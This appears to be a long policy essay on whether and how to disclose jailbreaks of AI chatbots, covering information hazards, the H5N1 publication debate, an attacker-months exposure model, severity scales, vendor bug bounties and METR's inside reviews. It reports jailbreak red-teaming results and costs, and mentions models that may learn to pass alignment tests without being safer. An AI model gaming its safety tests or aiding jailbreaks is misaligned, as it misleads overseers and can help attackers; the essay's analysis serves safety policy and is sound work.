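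On July 24, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it, citing a fear that releasing it would lead to more bans on models. The claim can't be checked while the jailbreak is secret, and Anthropic had disputed Pliny's previous claim. The stated reason still matters because Pliny had published freely in June, had not been deterred by terms of service, and had no employer or contract known to require silence. By this account, the fear of losing access to models changed Pliny's behavior.

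This was only one person's decision, and other outsiders kept publishing, including Cisco's researchers that same month, but nobody can count the reports that people chose not to make.

Coordinated disclosure would normally require a researcher to keep a universal jailbreak from the public, at least until the developer has had time to respond. But a researcher who fears another ban may keep it from the developer too. The developer then can't train a classifier against it, and the next person to find the technique may want to use it. A universal jailbreak is also far more likely than a minor one to provoke a ban, so the fear gives researchers the most reason to withhold the flaws that developers most need to know about.

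## How can the benefit of publishing be weighed against the harm?

Pliny withheld a jailbreak to avoid another ban. Kevin Esvelt withheld his worst transcripts because they might help an attacker, a danger that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom defines the term as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, so if a chatbot gives instructions for making a virus and half of them are wrong, only the correct half is an information hazard.

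Bostrom distinguishes several forms of information hazard, of which three matter most for AI flaws. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without details, because proof that something is possible may encourage others to try it. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to something already known. Someone who wants to do harm has to search many options for a good one, and experts who publicly worry about one option shorten the search.

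A chatbot's correct answer about a pathogen is a data hazard, while the news that it gave one is at most an idea or attention hazard. Attention hazards also weaken the defense, often used by companies, that an answer contained only public information. Bostrom considers it a mistake to think that repeating public information can do no further harm.

Trying to keep information secret can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a book that Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A company that threatens to sue a researcher may likewise signal to attackers that the flaw is worth looking for.

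Bostrom only catalogs the ways information can do harm, and deliberately doesn't weigh them against its benefits.

### When does knowledge help defenders more?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) attempt to weigh the benefit of publishing against the harm, but they consider only security and leave out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and holding laboratories to account.

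Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to an argument about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but released in stages because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics also drew on that field. One of two Brown University master's students who published their own copy of the model objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought people were applying conclusions from software security to AI without checking whether they fit.

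In their framework, publication does little to help attackers who would have learned the information anyway or who can't use it. It most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A trained biologist who can't get past a chatbot's safeguards is in that zone. Publication helps defenders if they didn't already know about the problem, if it gets more people working on the problem, if a good solution exists, and if that solution can reach everyone who needs it.

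Publishing a software flaw helps defenders because a programmer can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it out over the internet. Publishing a flaw in a lock helps them less, because locks are harder to fix. When a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in master-key systems in 2003, the only complete remedy was to stop using those systems, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing nuclear engineering designs helps defenders even less, since the blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

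Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws, because it often exploits people's habits instead of code. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch cannot stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security.

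They had in mind research that produces new models and code. A jailbreak of a commercial chatbot falls between their examples. The developer can update the chatbot for every user at once, as with a website, but may not be able to fix the flaw completely. The prompt used in the jailbreak has defensive value because it helps the developer train a classifier, while the model's answer is more like the centrifuge blueprint.

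Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common justification that someone else will soon publish anyway. If researchers reasoned that way, ten people who found the same flaw could each publish because they expected the others to, without any of them judging the danger.

### The bird flu papers

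Biologists argued publicly over this question in 2011 and 2012. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. In nature H5N1 rarely infects humans and hardly ever passes between them, but it is deadly. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites 340 deaths among 577 confirmed cases by January 2012. Some scientists thought these figures overstated the death rate because mild cases went uncounted.

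The two teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel with no power to block publication, to review them. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Board members explained their reasons in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and judged that full publication would do more harm than good. One of these members was David Relman, the microbiologist who later tested a chatbot and kept its maker's name secret.

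The plan depended on getting the missing details to scientists with a legitimate need, such as those who track the virus in birds. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that *Science* wanted a written plan for this. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that nobody could set up such a system in time. They noted that the experiments used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed. They preferred full publication.

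The board met again in March to consider revised versions, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the data could improve surveillance of wild viruses, and that withholding it would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse directly and soon. They doubted the health benefits would arrive quickly, because existing surveillance could not spot a dangerous strain before it spread.

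*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (Murdock and Koepsell, 2014) attributes the delay in publishing Fouchier's paper to the Dutch government's demand for an export license.

In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka attributes the reversal to the board's better understanding of what the work meant for public health. But Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work", because no agency was willing to distribute the details. If Berns is right, a system for restricted sharing has to exist before anyone needs it. Both the majority and the dissenters asked for such a system.

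Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, thought the experiments should never have taken place, in which case the question of publication would not have arisen. US policy moved partway toward that view. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes a series of rules, beginning in 2012, that require officials to review risky experiments before the government pays for them. But two years after the first of these rules, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who had served on the board, wrote in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

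Nobody is known to have used the papers in an attack, but attacks of this kind are so rare that the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that publication was safe.

The main reason for abandoning redaction applies less to AI. Laboratories and health authorities in many countries needed the flu data, whereas the details of a jailbreak are useful mainly to a few developers, whom a researcher can often reach privately. The other reason also applies to AI, because a skilled reader may be able to reconstruct a jailbreak from a vague description if it combines familiar techniques.

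### Counting attacker-months

Attackers can use a flaw from when they learn of it until the developer fixes it. A model with invented numbers shows how these two times trade off. Suppose 50 attackers want to misuse a chatbot, and each month that one of them has a working flaw counts as one attacker-month.

If a researcher publishes the technique, all 50 attackers have it at once, but the publicity makes the developer fix it within a month. The exposure is 50 attacker-months. If the technique stays secret, the developer feels no pressure and takes six months. Meanwhile, each attacker has a chance $r$ of finding the flaw alone in any given month. The chance that a particular attacker has found it by month $t$ is $1-(1-r)^t$, so the expected exposure is

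$$50\sum_{t=1}^{6}\left[1-(1-r)^t\right].$$

When $r$ is 2%, on average one attacker has the flaw in the first month and almost six have it by the sixth. The total over six months is about 20 attacker-months, less than half the exposure from publishing. A third option is a private report that gets the flaw fixed in two months, as coordinated disclosure is supposed to do.

| Attacker's monthly chance of finding the flaw | Published, fixed in 1 month | Secret, fixed in 6 months | Reported privately, fixed in 2 months |
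|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 20 | 3 |
| 5% | 50 | 48 | 7 |
| 10% | 50 | 89 | 15 |
| 20% | 50 | 152 | 28 |

Publication and six months of secrecy break even when $r$ is about 5%. The private report is better than publication unless $r$ is above 38%, but only because the developer acts quickly. If the fix takes six months, which may well happen, a private report gives the same exposure as secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI, the testing organization Gleave leads, but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

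The result depends heavily on whether attackers talk to one another. If the first to find the flaw immediately tells the other 49, six months of secrecy at an $r$ of 2% leads to about 271 attacker-months instead of 20, and the break-even point falls to about 0.1%. Attention hazards have the opposite effect. If publication attracts another 50 attackers, the exposure from publication doubles and the break-even point rises to about 11.5%.

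Nobody has measured $r$ for a real jailbreak, but some tests suggest how much it varies between products. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated the cost to an attacker of reliably jailbreaking four models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. If an attacker can get a working jailbreak for $300, keeping one particular jailbreak secret or fixing it protects very little. Secrecy protects more when a model's safeguards usually work.

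More recently, in November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of new models, put the chance of breaking the biological safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 6.2% per attempt. At that rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. But Gray Swan draws its attacks from red-teaming competitions, so an ordinary attacker would probably do worse.

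### When a fix fails or comes too late

In this model, publication helps only by speeding up the fix. Suppose the flaw has no fix, like the one in master-key locks. Over a year, publication leads to 600 attacker-months, while secrecy leads to about 73 if $r$ is 2% and about 277 if $r$ is 10%. Publication is then worse at every value of $r$ below 100%, unless it prompts another defense, such as customers giving up the product or the developer withdrawing it.

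Counting months also makes little sense if an attacker needs the flaw only once. Someone who gets a correct and complete answer about a biological weapon still has it after the developer fixes the chatbot. For such a flaw, it is better to count the attackers who ever learn of it. All 50 learn of it if it is published. If it is kept secret for six months, about six do when $r$ is 2% and about 23 when $r$ is 10%. If it is reported privately and fixed in two months, those numbers fall to about two and ten. By this count there is no break-even point, because a quick fix does not make up for telling everyone.

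Small differences in these numbers can matter a lot when the harm is catastrophic. If each attacker who knew about the flaw had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, revealing it to 50 attackers instead of six would add 4,400 expected deaths, which no plausible gain in public awareness would justify.

Secrecy has limits here too. If anyone who got the flaw were certain to succeed, it would only matter whether at least one of the 50 got it. With an $r$ of 2%, the chance of that is 87% within two months and 99.8% within six, so the developer would have to take the model offline at once. But most people with a jailbreak would fail in the laboratory or before reaching it, so the number of people who have one still matters.

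### Anthropic's severity scale

A researcher deciding whether to publish also needs to know how severe the flaw is. In July 2026, after the shutdown of Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
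| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes much effort and skill with AI models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

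If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or informational. Otherwise, the sum of the scores determines the level, up through low, medium and high to CJS-4, or critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can't lower the result, but they can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

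The score on the first axis can change over time. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that would have been severe in December 2021 scores zero today because other tools can now do the same thing. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe while it stays secret, until publishing it would do very little harm.

The discoverability axis is harder to defend. It scores a confidential finding lower than a public one, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its rating. This is reasonable as a measure of current danger, but a researcher's silence doesn't make a flaw harder for other people to find, which is what $r$ measures in the exposure model. A developer that relied on the score could treat a simple jailbreak as less urgent because an honest researcher had reported it privately. If the researcher then lost patience and published, the developer could correctly say that, under the scale,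 the researcher had made the flaw more severe.

A developer also has an interest in the rating that such a scale produces. By Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding on Fable 5, other models could do the same work, so the finding would probably rate CJS-0. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still sensible, but it would be better if someone other than the developer did the scoring. The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that it also considers a jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. The Forum is an industry group, so its system spreads the scoring among developers but doesn't make it independent of them.

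Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks and would cause problems if applied to biology. Its highest capability scores go to jailbreaks that help experts, but one of Anthropic's thresholds for biological risk concerns people with only a basic technical background. The scale's comparison with existing tools could also mislead, because help with a pathogen could be harmful even if it scored zero.

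### Publish, withhold or release in tiers?

People who want publication by default can argue that attackers are already looking for flaws, that companies fix the flaws their customers know about, and that without publication the public has to take a company's word for how safe its product is. Biologists have made a similar case. Holtcamp recounts that in 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a study of a possible attack on the US milk supply, although the government had asked it not to. The journal's editorial said that open inquiry ultimately makes the public safer.

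This position depends on the assumption that attackers will soon know about the flaw anyway and that publicity will produce a fix. That is plausible for a weakness that thousands of hobbyists are already probing, but much less plausible for a subtle technique that took a specialist months to find and that the developer doesn't know how to block.

The best argument for withholding by default is that publication is irreversible, whereas a researcher who waits a month can still publish. Relying on individual judgment also becomes riskier as more people find the same flaw. If ten researchers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous flaw is safe to publish, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will publish it. A shared rule against publishing would prevent this if everyone followed it.

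Withholding a flaw makes sense only if attackers are unlikely to find it themselves and the developer will fix it without public pressure. If the developer does nothing, the flaw stays unfixed and customers don't know to be careful. The people who know about the flaw also have to be trustworthy, and outsiders can't easily check that.

Tiered release gives the developer all the details immediately, gives other developers and governments what they need to test their own systems, and gives the public an outline. It does best in the exposure model as long as the developer acts within two months. If a leak gave the flaw to all 50 attackers on the first day and the fix still took two months, the exposure would be 100 attacker-months. With an $r$ of 2%, publishing at once would be the better choice only if the report leaked at least nearly half the time.

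Tiered release depends on someone keeping the tiers separate and on those who get the details acting on them. The flu board's first recommendation was a form of tiered release, and it failed because nobody would run the restricted tier. Private channels exist for reporting AI flaws, but a developer can ignore the reports. The researcher then has to choose between waiting longer and telling the public more.

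The choice is easier for flaws that cause harm without an attacker, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice, because publication warns the people at risk without helping anyone do harm. The three positions conflict most over universal jailbreaks for biological weapons, where the possible harm is greatest and $r$ is hardest to estimate, because the people whose successes would be evidence of it have strong reasons to hide them.

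## Do vetted testers and private bounties do enough?

AI companies try to get outsiders' help without letting dangerous findings spread. They invite testers or vet applicants, pay them for what they find and have them promise secrecy. Some also let outside reviewers read internal documents. These arrangements make leaks less likely, but the company usually decides who tests, what they test and what everyone else learns.

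### OpenAI's biology bounties

Since July 2025 OpenAI has announced four bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology. Participants try to find one prompt that, in a new chat, gets the model to answer every question in a fixed set.

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI invited some testers from its own list, and others had to apply with their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. It offered $25,000 to the first person to clear all ten questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept these prizes but explicitly required the prompt to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation.

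OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had only five questions and offered no prize for using several prompts. It covered only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. Testing ran from April 28 to July 27, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. Before that period ended, OpenAI made the bounty an ongoing private program and doubled the reward.

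| Announced | Model | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | $25,000 |
| July 2026, ongoing | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until July 27 | Not announced | $50,000 |

A bounty with fewer questions is easier to win if the questions are equally hard. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of succeeding on each question would succeed on all of them 11% of the time with ten questions and 33% of the time with five. But OpenAI may have written harder questions, and outsiders can't check because the questions are secret.

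Every participant signs a nondisclosure agreement. In the first three rounds it covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so even someone who tried for a month and failed could not report the failure. None of OpenAI's announcements gives the results of an earlier round, so the public doesn't know how many people took part, whether anyone won or what OpenAI fixed afterward. The larger reward doesn't show whether anyone won, because OpenAI might have raised it in either case.

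### Anthropic's closed and open tests

Anthropic has published results from two tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to defend against universal jailbreaks. The closed test was a bounty that invited testers to attack an early version. The open test was an online demonstration in February 2025 that anyone could try to break.

| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
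| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours of testing | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Length | About two months | About one week |
| Task | Ten questions | Eight questions about chemical weapons |
| Money | Up to $15,000 offered for a universal jailbreak | $55,000 paid to the winners |
| Universal jailbreak found? | No | Yes, one |

Four people in the demonstration got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had relied on the invited bounty alone, it might have overestimated its method.

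However, the two groups attacked different versions. The prototype in the bounty refused so many harmless requests that it was impractical. Anthropic then built a version for the public demonstration that increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. The public may have succeeded because that version's safeguards were less strict, though the questions and prizes also differed.

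Luck could also explain the difference. Suppose testers in both groups found universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would be

$$e^{-3000/3700} \approx 44\%.$$

The comparison therefore only suggests that open testing finds more flaws. It is better evidence for the narrower point that a week of public testing did not depend on Anthropic knowing whom to invite.

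The demonstration was also cheap. Its $55,000 in prizes came to about $15 per hour of testing, although most participants earned nothing. Anthropic still had to pay to run the model and judge the entries.

In May 2025 Anthropic opened another bounty through HackerOne, offering vetted testers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system before its release. *Constitutional Classifiers++* later reported more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming of a newer version, in which no attack got answers to all eight target questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. Since the shutdown of Fable 5, Anthropic has also run a HackerOne program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. It now combines a bounty for vetted applicants with a form that anyone can use for biology.

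Anthropic's results show that a company can keep dangerous prompts private and still publish the number of testers, the hours they spent and whether they succeeded. OpenAI could do the same for its biology bounties.

### Bigger rewards and university grants

OpenAI pays more for ordinary security holes. Pogorelec reports that in November 2026 it more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for good reports and loyalty can bring the total to $172,000, more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak.

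That gap may reflect competition from criminal buyers rather than less concern about biology at OpenAI. A thief can sell access to a company's private files, while a jailbreak may have fewer buyers. But the possible harm from a biological jailbreak is much greater, and most of it would fall on people outside the company, so a reward based on OpenAI's own losses would be too small.

OpenAI also agreed to top up rewards it had paid in the 30 days before the announcement. Hacktron received its payment on September 1, about a month too early to qualify.

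The same month, OpenAI said that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would join its next internal security sprint and use OpenAI's models to attack its defenses. Such testers can try things that would be illegal for a stranger, but they work on a project that OpenAI has planned.

Microsoft took a looser approach in July 2026 with its External Red Team Alliance. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* defends the alliance much as outside critics would, arguing that no single internal team has all the expertise it needs.

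The alliance has two parts. Microsoft gave money to 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no required results, because it did not want to steer the research toward its own products. It is also assembling a network of specialists who will take part in red-teaming directly. The gifts leave researchers free to criticize Microsoft, at least formally. Microsoft has not announced publication rules for the specialists, who will presumably see more.

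The gifts are small. Pistorius (2026) reports one of $25,000 to Emily Tseng's laboratory at the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) announced the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 laboratories received that much, the total would be $450,000. Each gift could pay for some computing or part of a student's time, but not for a sustained attack on a company's newest model. It also doesn't give a laboratory any access that ordinary customers lack.

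### Reviewers inside the company

Even vetted bounty hunters see a model only from the outside. METR, an evaluation organization, has had much deeper access to Anthropic. Its reviews cover whether AI models might act against their developers' wishes or speed up AI research dangerously, so they don't test for jailbreaks. But they show how outsiders can change their judgment after seeing a company's private evidence.

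In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

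The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew on the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but no other private evidence. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in the safeguards. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Private access changed the reasons for believing Anthropic's conclusion, though not the conclusion itself. This matters because limited abilities will stop being a protection as models improve.

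Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks for its November assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reported on a Japanese news site that Anthropic did not keep a veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

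Even so, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

### What METR saw and readers did not

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had described a large gain in research speed from AI, but less than a doubling.

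*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that statement with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

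The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it did not show how close that estimate was to two or how unsure the company was. A reader could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public would not have learned this without METR's access.

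However, the public couldn't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

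The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have read it differently. Even in the published benchmark analysis, estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method, and the figure is 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, as Lorica points out. Readers have to trust METR's judgment about which figure is most accurate.

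Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly, but the redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material served each purpose.

### How independent are invited reviewers?

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for these assessments but accepts access to models and free use of them from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Refusing payment removes one of the strongest reasons to please a client, but METR still depends on the companies for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that the need for good relationships with companies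 shaped the process and some of METR's judgments.

METR's list of model evaluations illustrates this dependence. METR produced 12 of the 15 listed reports in partnership with developers. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose parameters anyone can download. METR also says it occasionally tests models after release without involving the developer, but such tests can't reveal what a company knows privately.

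The November assessment suggests that an invited reviewer can still embarrass the company it reviews. METR published a less reassuring judgment than Anthropic's and told readers how much evidence was missing. Other reviewers might not do the same, particularly those who are paid or have only one client.

### Turning reviews into audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes making inside access routine. An auditor would use secure access to private information to check a company's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more documents would not be enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details confidential and only experts can interpret them.

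The four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. A company could then say which level of audit it had passed, not just that outsiders had tested its model.

For weapons-related flaws, an auditor could confirm, without revealing any of the techniques, that a company received 12 reports of serious jailbreaks and fixed 10 of them in an average of three weeks. The auditor could also count how many of the reported flaws the company's staff had missed, a figure that outsiders don't have.

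But an audit needs something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are planning to verify companies' claims before anyone has worked out how to measure the risk. Companies rarely make structured safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report alignment test results, but training may have taught the model to do well on the tests without making it safer. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while the judgments behind them are opaque.

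This objection is strongest for loss of control, which is Cotra's subject. It is weaker for jailbreaks, since an auditor can run a set of attacks and count how many work. But someone still has to choose the attacks and decide which answers are dangerous, and people who might disagree with those choices wouldn't see them if the audit were confidential.

### The case for and against nondisclosure agreements

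The best reason for secrecy is that nobody can withdraw a correct answer about a biological weapon once it is public. A bounty pays people to collect such answers, and a participant who posts one to prove a point could do more harm than the flaw would have done undiscovered. OpenAI warned in its 2024 paper on external red-teaming that the practice can itself create information hazards, and that managing them requires strict control over who sees the results.

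Secrecy can also lead to better tests, because a company is more likely to give testers a model without safeguards if it can hold them to an agreement. OpenAI has given the British government's AI Security Institute this kind of access.

A nondisclosure agreement does little to stop a malicious participant, however, because someone prepared to build a biological weapon will not worry much about breaching a contract. Vetting provides most of the protection against such people, and the agreement mainly restrains honest researchers. It usefully makes them more careful with dangerous material, but it also keeps them from sharing information that would not help anyone build a weapon.

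A private bounty doesn't ensure that other companies are warned about a flaw. The same jailbreak often works on several developers' models, but a tester who finds one in OpenAI's program can't tell Google about it without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI could pass it on through the agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, though the tester can't make sure that it does.

Secrecy about results also makes it hard to judge a company's claims. If OpenAI announced that 100 vetted experts had found no universal jailbreak, the experts could not tell readers whether they had spent 50 hours looking or 5,000. A complete ban on discussing findings may put off academics, who need to publish, and leave a narrower group of testers.

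A narrower agreement could keep prompts and answers secret indefinitely, but let participants disclose after a fixed period that they had found a serious flaw, when they reported it and whether the company had fixed it. These disclosures would give attackers some information about which model to try. The risk would be small if the flaw had been fixed and larger if not, so flaws that are hard to repair would need a longer waiting period.

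### Who chooses the testers?

Vetting doesn't have to make a test much weaker. Suppose 1,000 people outside a company, working independently, each have a 1% chance on average of finding a certain jailbreak. If the company accepts 100 of them at random, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will find it. If the company can pick 100 who each have a 3% chance, that rises to about 95%. A small group of good testers can find nearly as much as a large crowd, and far fewer people then know how to get dangerous answers.

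The calculation assumes that the company can recognize the right people. OpenAI asks applicants for an affiliation and relevant experience, which is a sensible way to keep out dangerous people but may also exclude a talented amateur. If a flaw depends on a language, profession or technique that nobody at the company thought of, the company may also fail to choose testers who could find it. Microsoft's network of regional experts or an open form like Anthropic's could help, but not if the flaw is in a product that the company has left out of the program.

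The company also decides what counts as success, and participants have no independent judge to ask. A jailbreak that gets answers to four of OpenAI's five questions might be worrying, but OpenAI decides whether it deserves a smaller award. A prompt that works but triggers moderation doesn't qualify for the main prize. That rule is sensible if moderators would stop a real attacker before they got the answer, but misleading if moderators would only close the account afterward.

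Private bounties differ most from ordinary coordinated disclosure when the company and the researcher disagree. A researcher who has reported a software flaw to a slow vendor can publish when the deadline passes, but a bounty participant has no deadline after which they can publish. David Relman, who still can't name the chatbot whose safeguards he found insufficient, is in much the same position.
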